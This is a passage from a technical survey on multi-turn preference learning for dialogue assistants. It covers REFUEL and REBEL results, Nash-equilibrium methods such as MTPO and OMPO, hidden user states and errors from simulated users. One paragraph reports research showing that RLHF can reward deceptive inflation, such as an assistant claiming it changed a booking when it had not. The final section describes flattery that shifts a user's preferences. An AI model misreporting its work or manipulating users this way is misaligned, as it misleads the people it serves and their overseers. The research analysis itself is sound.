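| Model | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REBEL, logged histories, last reply | 60.0 | 51.2 | 51.6 | 46.4 | 48.4 | 51.5 |
| REBEL, logged histories, any turn | 58.3 | 53.2 | 53.8 | 51.0 | 54.6 | 54.2 |
| REBEL, own histories, last reply | 55.2 | 51.6 | 54.2 | 52.4 | 57.8 | 54.2 |
| REFUEL after one update | 54.6 | 53.6 | 57.8 | 56.2 | 59.4 | 56.3 |
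| Llama 3.1 70B, no further training | 70.4 | 66.4 | 61.0 | 53.0 | 55.4 | 61.2 |

Each change raises the average by about 2.7 points, and together they raise it by 4.8. They help most late in the conversation. At the first turn, where there is no earlier reply to learn from, REFUEL is the weakest of the four trained models. A second update raised its average only slightly, to 56.6.

Llama 3.1 70B starts far ahead and falls behind REFUEL at the fourth and fifth turns, though its average remains higher. With 500 comparisons, each win rate has a standard error of about 2 points, so REFUEL's four-point lead at the fifth turn is suggestive but not conclusive. The baselines also differ in the length of their training conversations, not only in who wrote the history. In the logged data, 54% of the training conversations have one turn and only 3% have five, while REFUEL and the third baseline train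 equally on all five lengths. Some of their advantage at later turns may come from more training on long conversations.

In a second experiment, the user's questions came from the datasets and didn't depend on the assistant's replies. REFUEL won 82.8% of comparisons against the original model on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues and 79.6% on UltraInteract. REBEL trained on its own histories won 80.2% and 73.4%. On UltraInteract, optimizing long-term reward from logged histories won only 34.4%, compared with 70.4% for training the last reply alone. Optimizing long-term reward therefore doesn't reliably help when the histories come from another policy.

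### Multi-turn training since 2024

By 2026 some developers were training on whole simulated conversations. *MIMESIS* (2026) has the assistant talk to a fixed user simulator, scores the outcome and updates the policy with GRPO, leaving the user's text out of the loss. GRPO averages final scores directly, so luck increases the variance of the updates without creating DPO's bias. DPO remains in use, for example in *TurnWise* (2026), which adds synthetic multi-turn pairs to the preference data for Olmo 3 7B, with a stronger model's replies as preferred and a weaker model's as rejected.

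The evidence on whether interaction helps is mixed. Wang and colleagues compared training a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model on fixed histories with training it on its own conversations with a simulated user. Interaction raised accuracy in a mathematics dialogue task from 85.0% to 89.3%, but in document editing it lowered the score for overlap with a target text from 33.8 to 26.1. With a simulator fine-tuned on conversations from a larger model, the results rose to 91.5% and 34.6, so the loss in editing came largely from how the simulated user behaved.

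*DRIFT* helps explain why mathematics benchmarks can understate the advantage of multi-turn over single-turn training. Single-turn training came close on these benchmarks, mainly because the model got more answers right at the first attempt. But only multi-turn training taught the model to correct its answers after negative feedback, and its gains extended to other kinds of task, where single-turn training brought little improvement.

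Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) found in *RTPO* that histories can also diverge within an agent's own training run. An agent may act on a shortened or summarized transcript while the training code recalculates its probabilities from the full one. Long conversations may also finish after shorter ones have already changed the policy. RTPO keeps the exact text the agent saw, branches from a shared transcript as REFUEL does, and trains the last turn first, so that each earlier turn learns with improved later replies. On tasks with tools, it outperformed methods that assign credit to whole trajectories by 21.5% and turn-level methods by 10.8%. Its convergence theorem assumes a finite number of states and replies and sufficient exploration at every turn, so it does not resolve the difficulties of long transcripts.

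The strongest evidence for fixed histories comes from *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026). They trained a 3-billion-parameter model one reply at a time on transcripts of real people talking to chatbots. It beat the original model and every model trained with a role-playing simulator, winning between 57% and 68% of comparisons. Against a model trained with a simulator fine-tuned on real users' messages, it won 49%, effectively a tie. So realistic histories from another policy can be more useful for training than a model's own histories with an unrealistic user. However, the test favored this method, because the WildBench benchmark supplies a logged conversation and tests only the next reply, so no model had to continue from its own earlier replies.

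## Preferences that no reward function explains

Most of the guarantees so far assume that every conversation has a hidden reward and that raters tend to choose the conversation with the higher one. But preferences can be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A, and then no reward fits them. For such cases, theorists have proposed aiming for a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons against any other policy. Some algorithms provably reach this target in multi-turn dialogue, but the theorems bound the number of exact policy updates needed, not the number of human judgments.

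### A cycle of three conversations

Suppose raters compare three conversations about a broken printer. A is brief, B is thorough and C is friendly. A third of the raters rank them A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Each rater is consistent, but two-thirds of the raters prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A.

To match these choices, a Bradley–Terry reward would need

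$$r(A)-r(B)=r(B)-r(C)=r(C)-r(A)=\ln 2.$$

The three reward differences always add up to zero, but matching the preferences would require them to add up to $3 \ln 2 \approx 2.08$. If raters compare every pair equally often, the best fit gives all three conversations the same reward and so predicts a 50% chance for every pair, an error of 17 percentage points that more data doesn't reduce. If raters compare only A with B and B with C, the fit looks perfect, but it predicts that A beats C 80% of the time, when the true figure is 33%.

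Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, cite psychological evidence that a single person's choices can be cyclic. They add that averages over a population are unlikely to be consistent even if each person's choices are. They also worry that if half the population prefers one style and half another, a small estimation error will give one style a slightly higher reward, and a policy that maximizes this reward will drop the other entirely. In their simulated control tasks with cyclic preferences, training on a fitted reward always ended in a deterministic policy.

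### A policy that no other policy beats

Write $P(\pi\succ\pi')$ for the probability that a rater prefers a conversation from $\pi$ to one from $\pi'$. The new target is

$$\pi^\star\in\arg\max_\pi\min_{\pi'}P(\pi\succ\pi').$$

This policy is a Nash equilibrium of a game in which two players each choose a policy and try to win the comparison. The game is symmetric, so the equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against any opponent. Social choice theorists call it a minimax winner or von Neumann winner. In the printer example, it produces A, B and C a third of the time each, and every opponent wins exactly half the comparisons. A policy that always produced A would lose two-thirds of its comparisons with C.

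Swamy and colleagues note that if a reward does explain the preferences, the minimax winner is also the policy that maximizes that reward. This is true for single replies but can fail over several turns when the user is unpredictable. In the technical support example, the ambitious fix had the higher expected score but won only 49% of comparisons, so without a KL penalty the equilibrium policy always proposes the modest fix. DPO was also biased toward the modest fix, but here the bias is part of the objective, which depends only on how often a policy wins, not by how much. A developer who trusts the size of the scores should maximize expected reward instead.

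### Learning by self-play

Swamy and colleagues prove that training a single policy is enough to find an equilibrium, which avoids the often unstable process of training two policies against each other. Because one player's win is the other's loss, two copies of the same learning algorithm that start with the same policy will keep making the same updates. In practice, the learner generates several conversations, has a rater compare them, and uses each conversation's share of wins as its reward.

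The theorem covers the average of the policies produced during training. The latest policy may be much worse than that average, because it can keep cycling among A, C and B. If it mostly produces A, C wins most often, so the policy shifts toward C. Then B wins most often, so the policy shifts toward B, and then back toward A.

A KL penalty can stop this. Lang and colleagues use one in MTPO (multi-turn preference optimization), and they prove that the latest policy converges. Their regularized preference is

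$$P_\beta(\pi\succ\pi')=P(\pi\succ\pi')-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

with both divergences taken over whole conversations. This game has exactly one equilibrium. From here on, $\pi^\star$ is that policy.

The penalty limits how far the equilibrium can diverge from the reference over a whole conversation, however many turns it has. A policy that beats the reference every time gains only half a point over a tie, so the equilibrium's divergence from the reference can't exceed $1/(2\beta)$. In the ten-turn example, a policy that always gives the good reply has a divergence of 6.9 from the coin-toss policy, so it can be the equilibrium only if $\beta$ is at most 0.072. With 100 turns, $\beta$ must be at most 0.0072. The equilibrium can also lose more than half of its unpenalized comparisons to a policy that diverges further from the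 reference.

### An opponent that starts from the first turn

MTPO improves each reply using a Q-function based on preferences. For policy $\pi$ and opponent $\pi'$,

$$Q^{\pi,\pi'}(s_h,y_h)=\mathbb E_\pi\Big[P(\tau\succ\pi')-\beta\sum_{h'=h}^{H}\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})[s_{h'}]\;\Big|\;s_h,y_h\Big].$$

Here $P(\tau\succ\pi')$ is the probability that the finished conversation $\tau$ is preferred to a conversation from $\pi'$, and $\mathrm{KL}(\cdot)[s]$ is the divergence between two policies' replies to transcript $s$.

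The policy $\pi$ continues from the transcript $s_h$, while the opponent starts a new conversation. Lang and colleagues explain that this is because the best policy should also beat policies that would never have reached this transcript. In the sum version of the ten-turn example, suppose the coin-toss policy plays against itself and gives five bad replies in a row. Ignoring the penalty, its chance of winning is now 17%, compared with 83% after five good replies. If the opponent always started from the same transcript, both chances would be 50%, and the value function would not reflect the quality of the first five replies.

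The proof that this Q-function works is a version of the performance-difference identity. Take any policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ and an opponent $\bar\pi$. Write $Q$ for $Q^{\pi,\bar\pi}$ and $Q(s,\pi)$ for its average over the replies of $\pi$. Then

$$P_\beta(\pi\succ\bar\pi)-P_\beta(\pi'\succ\bar\pi)=\mathbb E_{\pi'}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\Big[Q(s_h,\pi)-Q(s_h,\pi')+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})[s_h]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})[s_h]\Big].$$

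The difference in win rates over whole conversations is therefore a sum of differences at single turns, even though no turn has a reward.

### Why the local updates add up

MTPO starts from the reference policy. At every transcript, update $t$ changes the policy to

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid s)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid s)^{\beta\eta_t}\,\pi_t(y\mid s)^{1-\beta\eta_t}\,e^{\eta_tQ^{\pi_t,\pi_t}(s,y)},\qquad \eta_t=\frac{2}{\beta(t+2)}.$$

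This is a mirror-descent step, which raises the probability of replies with a high Q-value while keeping the new policy close to the old one. It also moves the policy toward the reference policy, with a weight of 20% at $t=8$ and about 2% at $t=100$.

The convergence proof tracks the divergence of the current policy from the equilibrium:

1. A standard mirror-descent inequality shows that, at each transcript, the update shrinks $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^\star\|\pi_t)[s]$ by a factor of $1-\beta\eta_t$. It also adds an error of order $\eta_t^2$ and a term proportional to the regularized gap between $\pi_t$ and $\pi^\star$ at that transcript.
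2. Average these inequalities over the transcripts that $\pi^\star$ reaches and add them up over the turns. The divergences at single turns then sum to the divergence over whole conversations. By the identity above, the gaps sum to $P_\beta(\pi_t\succ\pi_t)-P_\beta(\pi^\star\succ\pi_t)$.
3. The first of these probabilities is exactly 1/2, because a policy ties with itself. The second is at least 1/2, because $\pi^\star$ is the equilibrium. The gaps therefore can't increase the bound, and the proof drops them.
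4. What remains is a divergence that shrinks by a factor of $1-2/(t+2)$ at each update, plus an error that falls like $1/t^2$. Applying this repeatedly gives a bound that falls like $1/t$.

The result is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^\star\|\pi_t)\le\frac{32\,H\,M^2}{\beta^2(t+1)},\qquad M\le\max\Big\{4\beta H\log\frac1{\pi_{\min}},\,1\Big\},$$

where $M$ bounds the size of the Q-values and $\pi_{\min}$ is the smallest nonzero probability that the reference policy gives to any reply.

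### The size of the constant

When the first expression in the maximum is the larger one, $\beta$ cancels and the bound becomes

$$\frac{512\,H^3\log^2(1/\pi_{\min})}{t+1}.$$

The number of updates grows with the cube of the number of turns, $H$, so doubling the turns multiplies the updates by eight. One factor of $H$ comes from adding up the errors over the turns. The other two come from the KL penalties in the Q-function, because their sum can grow with the length of the conversation and the proof squares that sum.

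A divergence of 0.02 keeps the policy's win rate against any opponent within ten percentage points of the equilibrium's. With two possible replies, a reference policy that chooses between them with equal probability, ten turns and $\beta=0.1$, the theorem guarantees this divergence after about 12 million updates. If the reference policy can instead produce every 200-token reply from a vocabulary of 100,000, $\pi_{\min}$ is at most $10^{-1000}$, the magnitude of its logarithm is at least 2,303, and the guarantee takes about 140 trillion updates. A version of the theorem in the appendix has a constant 16 times smaller, but it still requires more than 8 trillion. Treating each token as a decision makes the bound 200 times larger, because the bound grows with the cube of the horizon, which becomes 200 times longer, but only with the square of the logarithm, which becomes 200 times smaller.

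A single update can also require many comparisons, because the theorem assumes a table with a separate entry for every transcript and an exact Q-value for every reply. If the user picks one of two messages each time, the ten-turn example has about 1.4 million Q-values. Each is a win probability, and estimating one to a standard error of 0.01 takes up to 2,500 comparisons, so estimating all of them separately would take up to about 3.5 billion comparisons per update.

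In *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, Wang and colleagues reduce the search for a von Neumann winner to problems that existing learning algorithms can solve. If preferences depend only on the final state, they use algorithms for environments whose rewards change from one round to the next. If preferences depend on the whole conversation, they use optimistic maximum likelihood. They acknowledge that this limits the method's applicability, especially when the learner has to generalize across states, as it must in dialogue.

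### Teaching a simulated student

Lang and colleagues tested a practical version of MTPO that differs from the one in the theorem. A neural network estimates the values, a preference model trained in advance replaces the rater, and the update omits the term that keeps each policy close to the previous one. They also tested MTPO-τ, whose opponent is a mixture of the current policy and the reference.

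In the Education Dialogue environment, a teacher model explains a topic such as photosynthesis to a student model with its own learning habits. Google's Gemini Ultra generated the original conversations and the preferences, which were based on clarity, enthusiasm and openness to questions as well as whether the student understood. The trained models were T5 language models with 770 million or 3 billion parameters. The table gives MTPO-τ's win rates as percentages, each based on 1,600 conversations judged by Flan-T5 XL or 1,000 judged by Gemini Ultra.

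| Opponent | Flan-T5 XL as judge | Gemini Ultra, 770M model | Gemini Ultra, 3B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 90.7 | 91.4 | 95.9 |
| Single-turn RLHF | 64.6 | 72.3 | 95.1 |
| Multi-turn RLHF | 58.8 | 71.2 | 86.1 |
| MTPO | 56.1 | – | – |

For single-turn RLHF, the judge compared two replies to the same transcript and predicted which would lead to the better interaction. Playing out both conversations before judging them barely helped, since MTPO-τ still won 63.4% of comparisons against the baseline trained this way. MTPO-τ's advantage over multi-turn RLHF is less certain with the Flan-T5 judge, where the standard deviation across training runs was 3.1 points. The larger margins come from Gemini Ultra, which also labeled the training data, so they measure how well the models learned to produce conversations that Gemini Ultra rates as better.

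These results don't show that MTPO did better because of cycles. The Flan-T5 model's judgments of all 28 pairings of the eight methods fit a single ranking, although individual conversations could still form cycles. The second environment, Car Dealer, is more informative because its preferences come from a reward. A 770-million-parameter T5 model tries to sell a car at the highest possible price, and a Bradley–Terry model turns the prices from two conversations into a preference.

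| Training signal | Average sale price, five runs |
|---|---|
| True price | 58.4 ± 0.3 |
| True preferences, with MTPO | 57.1 ± 0.2 |
| Learned reward model, with RLHF | 53.2 ± 0.3 |
| Learned preference model, with MTPO | 58.6 ± 0.3 |

With true preferences, MTPO came within 1.3 points of training on the price itself. With learned models, it beat RLHF by 5.4 points, even though a reward function explained the preferences exactly. Lang and colleagues suggest that a preference model may generalize better than a reward model because it depends less on the policy that produced the data. This could also explain the advantage in Education Dialogue.

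Dropping the reward doesn't help if the preference labels are poor. When Lang and colleagues trained on single-turn preferences, the Nash method won only 37% of comparisons against ordinary RLHF. They think the method moved further from the reference policy to exploit an inaccurate preference model.

### A comparison at every turn

Wu, Viano and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Step Alignment as Markov Games*, assume that a rater compares the two conversations after every turn. Each player tries to maximize

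$$\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H}P\big([s_h,y_h]\succ[s'_h,y'_h]\big)\Big],$$

where $[s_h,y_h]$ is the first player's transcript up to and including its latest reply. Over ten turns the players share ten points, and the equilibrium policy gets at least five against any opponent.

This gives the learner more information, but it also changes what the learner optimizes. If a clarifying question is certain to lose the comparison at its own turn and lead to a win at the next, it only breaks even over the two turns. A policy could also win the first nine comparisons, lose the last and score nine out of ten, even though raters prefer the other conversation as a whole. Wu and colleagues want early turns to count more, by analogy with people mastering simpler tasks first. Lang and colleagues' objection to judging a reply before the conversation has unfolded applies here too.

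Wu and colleagues analyze two algorithms. MPO (multi-step preference optimization) resembles MTPO without the pull toward the reference, and needs

$$\frac{16H^4\log(1/\pi_{\min})}{\varepsilon^2}$$

updates for the average policy to be within $\varepsilon$ points of an equilibrium. Swamy and colleagues' rate for comparisons at the end only is $H^2/\varepsilon^2$. The extra $H^2$ reflects the change of scale, since the players now compete for $H$ points instead of one.

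The real improvement comes from OMPO, the optimistic version. "Optimistic" here has nothing to do with exploration. The algorithm doubles the payoffs against the current opponent and subtracts those against the previous one, which amounts to predicting that the opponent will keep moving in the same direction. In the printer example, a learner whose opponent is shifting toward A starts moving toward C early, which dampens the endless chase. OMPO needs

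$$\frac{10H\log(1/d_{\min})}{\eta\,\varepsilon}$$

updates, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $d_{\min}$ is the smallest probability with which the reference policy reaches a transcript and gives a particular reply. Halving the error takes twice as many updates instead of four times as many. MTPO's bound also implies a fourfold increase, because the error in the win rate is proportional to the square root of the divergence.

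When the state is the transcript, $d_{\min}$ shrinks exponentially with the number of turns, so its logarithm adds another factor of $H$ to the one already in the formula. If the user always answers the same way, the ten-turn example with two replies and a coin-toss reference takes about 440,000 updates with MPO and 2,000 with OMPO to reach a gap of half a point. With 200-token replies, the numbers are at least 1.5 billion and 6.5 million. An unpredictable user makes $d_{\min}$ even smaller. Like MTPO's theorem, both results assume exact updates and do not bound the number of comparisons.

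In ten small random environments where exact updates were possible, OMPO was very close to equilibrium after 100 updates, while MPO took 2,000. For dialogue, Wu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on the MT-bench-101 benchmark, with a small preference model in place of the rater. GPT-4o mini rated each turn from 1 to 10.

| Method | Best average over three iterations |
|---|---|
| Original model | 6.22 |
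| DPO on whole conversations | 6.36 |
| Step-DPO, on single steps | 6.55 |
| SPPO, a self-play method on whole conversations | 6.58 |
| MPO | 6.74 |
| OMPO | 6.78 |

The gains are modest, and long-term planning can't explain them. To save computation in this experiment, Wu and colleagues replaced the Q-value in MPO and OMPO with the preference between two replies to the same transcript, so neither method accounted for later turns. When they included the rest of the conversation in MPO, the win rate was slightly higher in the first two iterations and about the same by the end.

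### Removing the penalty's bias

A KL penalty makes the latest policy converge, but to the equilibrium of a modified game. Chen, Zhou and Du (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, prove that optimistic updates can reach the original equilibrium without a penalty. After an initial period, the error in the latest policy shrinks by a constant factor at every update. The theorem requires an equilibrium that gives every option a positive probability. The printer example has one, but it would not if we added a fourth conversation that loses to A, B and C more than half the time, because the equilibrium would give that conversation zero probability. The condition seems unlikely to hold when the options are all possible replies.

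Work in 2026 has mostly continued to study single replies. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026), for example, studies exploration in a KL-regularized game between two policies that answer the same prompt. *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (2026) addresses uncertainty about the preferences.

*From Dueling Bandits to Episodic MDPs* (2025) studies several linked decisions, with preferences that can change over time. Its objective is a high Borda score, an option's average win rate against all the alternatives. This score exists even when preferences are cyclic, but adding weak alternatives can change which option scores highest. The feedback compares choices at individual states, and the paper leaves von Neumann winners and comparisons of whole trajectories to future work.

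## Users with hidden goals, and simulated users

Every theorem so far assumes that the user's next message is drawn from a fixed distribution $T(\cdot\mid s_h,y_h)$, which depends only on the transcript and the assistant's latest reply. Real users also have goals, knowledge and moods that the transcript shows only in part. This assumption still holds if the state is the whole transcript, but the amount of data needed for learning can then grow exponentially with the length of the conversation. Developers who can't collect that much data from people use simulated users, whose errors accumulate from turn to turn.

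### Why the transcript is enough in principle

Suppose each user has a hidden type $z$, such as a goal, which occurs in the population with probability $p(z)$. A user of type $z$ opens with $x_1$ with probability $\rho(x_1\mid z)$ and later writes $x$ with probability $P(x\mid s,y,z)$. By Bayes' rule,

$$p(z\mid s_h)\propto p(z)\,\rho(x_1\mid z)\prod_{i=1}^{h-1}P(x_{i+1}\mid s_i,y_i,z),\qquad T(x\mid s_h,y_h)=\sum_z p(z\mid s_h)\,P(x\mid s_h,y_h,z).$$

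The assistant sees only the transcript, so its reply probabilities are the same for every user type and cancel. The distribution $T$ therefore depends only on the transcript and the latest reply, however complicated the hidden type is. The same argument works for moods that change during the conversation, which Li and colleagues represent as a latent state that evolves with each reply.

This $T$ describes a population of users, so it changes when the mix of users changes. Suppose half of all users are novices, and that 90% of novices but only 30% of experts open with "it doesn't work". A user who opens that way then has a 75% chance of being a novice. If novices later make up a fifth of users, the chance falls to 43%, even though no individual behaves differently. The cancellation also fails if the logged assistant knew more than the transcript shows, as a human agent would after looking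 up the customer's account.

The main cost is that the learner can't pool data from different transcripts, which almost never recur.

### Hidden states that affect only the rating

*A Theoretical Framework for Partially-Observed Reward States in RLHF* (Kausik, Mutti and colleagues, 2024) shows how to avoid part of this difficulty when the hidden state affects the user's ratings but not what happens next. The observed state $s_h$ follows ordinary Markov transitions. The user also has an internal state $u_h$, such as frustration, which can depend on everything that has happened so far. The reward is $r_h(s_h,u_h,y_h)$, and the learner sees only a yes-or-no signal whose probability depends on this reward. These signals arrive at $p$ of the $H$ turns, so a single rating at the end means $p=1$.

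For their guarantees, Kausik and colleagues assume that an unknown function from a known class computes the internal state exactly from the observed history. The reward is then an unknown function of the history, while the transitions still depend only on the short state.

The assistant still needs the conversation history. Suppose each user message after the first signals understanding with probability 1/2, and a conversation earns a reward of 1 if the assistant explains until the first such signal and gives only short answers from then on. If the third message has no signal, the second is equally likely to have had one or not. A policy based only on the latest message and the turn number will then choose the wrong kind of response half the time, so it fails in at least a quarter of all conversations, however much data it has.

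Their algorithm, POR-UCRL, repeats three steps:

1. Fit the reward functions to the signals by least squares, and estimate the transitions by maximum likelihood.
2. Keep every reward function and transition model that the data don't rule out.
3. Run the policy that has the highest value under any remaining combination.

The number of conversations is of order

$$\frac{p^2HS^2A}{\varepsilon^2}+\frac{p^2d_Ed_C}{\varepsilon^2},$$

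ignoring logarithms. Here $d_E$ is the eluder dimension of the reward class and $d_C$ is the logarithm of its effective size. If each reward is at most 1, the total is at most $p$, and converting to the unit-total scale removes the factor $p^2$. The first term is then linear in $H$. For ten turns, two replies and $\varepsilon=0.05$, it is 800,000 when the state is the turn number and about $4\times10^{15}$ when the state is one of the 699,050 transcripts that two possible user messages per turn allow.

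The second term can still be exponential, because the reward is a function of the history. Kausik and colleagues illustrate this with a combination lock, which resembles the all-or-nothing version. The lock may click after a correct digit, but only if all the earlier digits were also correct. If it clicks half the time, seven attempts without a click are strong evidence that a digit is wrong. With two options per digit, about 70 attempts are usually enough to open a ten-digit lock.

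POR-UCRL estimates the reward for each turn separately, so its guarantee doesn't reflect this shortcut. Kausik and colleagues therefore analyze GOLF, an existing algorithm that learns Q-functions over the whole history. They measure how hard a turn is to learn once the earlier turns are nearly right. For the lock, this measure equals the number of options $A$, whereas the standard measure is at least $A^H-2$. They recommend one shared network for all turns, since separate networks would lose this advantage.

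If the only signal comes at the end, any algorithm has regret of order at least $\sqrt{A^HT}$ over $T$ attempts. Ignoring constants, bringing the average loss below 0.05 takes at least about 410,000 attempts for ten digits and 420 million for 20. Frequent feedback helps because each signal depends on the whole history up to that point.

Learning from comparisons requires a further change, because an algorithm that simply maximizes the margin of victory would pair a good policy with a terrible one. Kausik and colleagues avoid this by generalizing the way *Dueling RL* chooses its pairs. The resulting regret has the same form, but the stated bound leaves out the increase due to saturation.

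### When the hidden state also shapes the messages

Frustration usually changes both what a user writes and how they rate the conversation. This breaks the assumption that transitions depend only on a short observed state, so the problem becomes a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which a hidden state influences both the messages and the reward. Learning in POMDPs takes exponentially many samples in the worst case. In *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?*, Liu, Chung and colleagues (2022) prove that a polynomial number is enough if the observations are "weakly revealing", which roughly means that different mixtures of hidden states produce detectably different observations. Their algorithm combines maximum likelihood with optimism.

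The all-or-nothing version shows why this condition helps. Let the hidden state record whether the assistant has made a mistake. If the user's messages are the same in either case, the learner has to search through all 1,024 patterns. But suppose the user says thanks 60% of the time before any mistake and 50% of the time after one. About 200 conversations per reply are enough to detect this difference at two standard errors, so the learner can work out the replies one turn at a time. Ten turns then take around 4,000 conversations. A hundred turns take around 40,000, whereas a blind search would have to go through $2^{100}$ patterns. At ten turns the blind search needs fewer conversations, so the advantage appears only when conversations are longer.

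Hidden states can increase the amount of data needed for learning even when the observations are informative. *Lower Bounds for Learning in Revealing POMDPs* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2023) studies problems in which revealing the hidden state may take several observations. The number of samples must grow at least like $S^{1.5}$, where $S$ is the number of hidden states, compared with $S$ when the states are visible. Regret must grow at least like $T^{2/3}$, so halving the average loss takes eight times as much data, instead of four times as much when the states are visible.

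The rater may also see too little of what the assistant does. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) proves that RLHF then favors policies whose conversations look good to the rater. For example, an assistant might report that it has changed a booking when it hasn't (deceptive inflation), or spend effort on showing its work at the expense of the task (overjustification). The paper also proves that policies that maximize apparent quality show at least one of these failures. A better model of the user wouldn't solve this, because the rater still couldn't check enough of what the assistant did.

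### How errors in a simulator add up

Let $T$ be the real user's distribution over replies and $\hat T$ a simulated user's. Suppose the total variation distance between them is at most $\delta$ for every transcript and assistant reply, meaning that the probability of any event differs by at most $\delta$ between the two. Suppose also that the total reward lies between 0 and 1 and that both users have the same distribution of opening messages.

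To compare a policy's real value $J$ with its simulated value $\hat J$, replace the simulated replies with real ones one at a time. Let $J_k$ be the policy's value when the real user writes the first $k$ replies and the simulator writes the rest. The values $J_k$ and $J_{k-1}$ differ only in who writes the $k$-th reply. If $v(x)$ is the expected total reward after message $x$, then for any transcript

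$$\Big|\sum_x\big(T(x\mid s,y)-\hat T(x\mid s,y)\big)v(x)\Big|\le\delta,\qquad 0\le v(x)\le1.$$

There are $H-1$ user replies between the assistant's turns, so

$$|J-\hat J|\le\sum_{k=1}^{H-1}|J_k-J_{k-1}|\le(H-1)\delta\le H\delta.$$

For ten turns, $H\delta$ is 0.1 if $\delta=0.01$. At $\delta=0.1$ it is 1, which covers the whole range of scores and guarantees nothing.

Errors of this size can occur. Suppose a flawless assistant talks to a simulated user who never gives up, and to real people who give up with probability 5% after each of its first nine replies. Giving up counts as failure, so the assistant scores 1 in simulation and 0.95⁹ ≈ 0.63 with people.

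A policy that is optimal in simulation can lose up to $2H\delta$ compared with the best policy for real users, because the simulator may overestimate the value of the first policy and underestimate the value of the second. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 0.05 therefore requires $\delta\le0.0025$ for ten turns and $\delta\le0.00025$ for 100. Running more simulated conversations doesn't reduce this error. Training can also lead the assistant into transcripts where the simulator is least realistic.

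### How simulated users differ from people

Measured differences are far larger than these limits. In *AutoSim* (2026), a simulated search user wrote 37.5 words per message, compared with 12.8 for real users. A classifier ranked a random simulated message as more artificial than a random real one 88% of the time. If the total variation distance between the two message distributions is $\delta$, no classifier can exceed $1-(1-\delta)^2/2$ on this measure, so $\delta$ is at least 0.51. Several kinds of prompting failed to close the gap, but *AutoSim* (2026) closed it by changing the model's weights.

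This figure is only a rough guide to the $\delta$ in the bound, because the classifier compared messages from different transcripts. Many of the differences may also be harmless, since the proof uses only the value $v(x)$ of each message. Extra politeness, for example, doesn't matter if the conversation ends equally well. Experiments that measure success with real people are therefore more informative.

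In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play customers in 165 airline and retail tasks from the benchmark τ-bench. The same agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users. An error of 0.016 per turn could produce that gap in a ten-turn conversation. The simulators gave more information at once and criticized the agent less. About 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's. Zhou and colleagues also scored 31 simulators from 0 to 100 on how closely they resembled people in behavior, outcomes and ratings. The best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another.

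The automatic score was also inaccurate, and even a perfect simulated user wouldn't correct such errors in the reward. People judged that 70.6% of the conversations that failed the benchmark's database check were successful, and that 33% of those that passed were unsuccessful or only partly successful.

Averages can hide large differences between groups. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent on retail tasks succeeded with 50.6% of US participants who spoke Standard American English and 39.4% of those who spoke African American Vernacular English. The average difference between simulated and human success, across six levels of difficulty, was 11.7 percentage points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. Some of the difference between simulated and human success would appear even with a perfect simulator, because the difficulty levels are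 noisy estimates from five simulated runs per task. That noise doesn't explain the difference between the groups, who faced the same pool of tasks. Changing only the simulator's underlying model also moved the agent's success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%.

### Whether gains in simulation carry over

Suh and colleagues trained otherwise identical assistants with different simulated users. Each simulator had a hidden goal that the judge could see but the assistant couldn't. One simulator was a language model instructed to role-play a user, and another was the same model after fine-tuning on real users' messages. The table's first two rows are judge scores out of 100. The last row is the share of comparisons that the trained assistant won against the original in a study with 283 people.

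| Tested with | Original assistant | Trained with role-playing user | Trained with fine-tuned user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-playing user | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Fine-tuned user | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| People | – | 50.6% | 58.1% |

The role-playing simulator produced a gain of 20 points that people didn't notice. Tests with the fine-tuned simulator exposed part of the problem without any new human data. In a related test, an assistant trained on real opening messages and role-played replies fell further behind in later turns, as expected if errors accumulate.

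The human study covered only writing tasks, and participants chose between two replies at every turn, so it didn't directly measure the quality of whole conversations. Its result isn't universal, since *CollabLLM*, which also used a role-playing simulator, improved satisfaction among real users.

Fine-tuning a simulator on real messages doesn't work for every task either. In Zhou and colleagues' customer service tasks, a small simulator fine-tuned on real chat messages scored 62.0 for resemblance, below most general-purpose models. They attribute this to its difficulty following the detailed role instructions. A simulator good enough for open-ended writing may therefore be unsuitable for a task with specific facts and constraints.

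### Users whose preferences change

Even with a perfect simulator, it is unclear how to evaluate a conversation that changes what the user wants. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) represents the user's preferences and beliefs at turn $h$ by $\theta_h$. The assistant's reply affects both the next state and $\theta_{h+1}$, and each $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta$. Adding $\theta$ to the state makes the process Markov again, but it doesn't determine which $R_\theta$ should be used to evaluate the conversation.

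Suppose a writer asks for frank criticism and at first values each frank reply at 1 and each flattering reply at 0. One flattering reply permanently changes these values to 0 for frank replies and 2 for flattering ones. The table compares ten frank replies with ten flattering ones.

| Preferences that judge the conversation | Frank | Flattering |
|---|---|---|
| Those at the start | 10 | 0 |
| Those at each turn | 10 | 18 |
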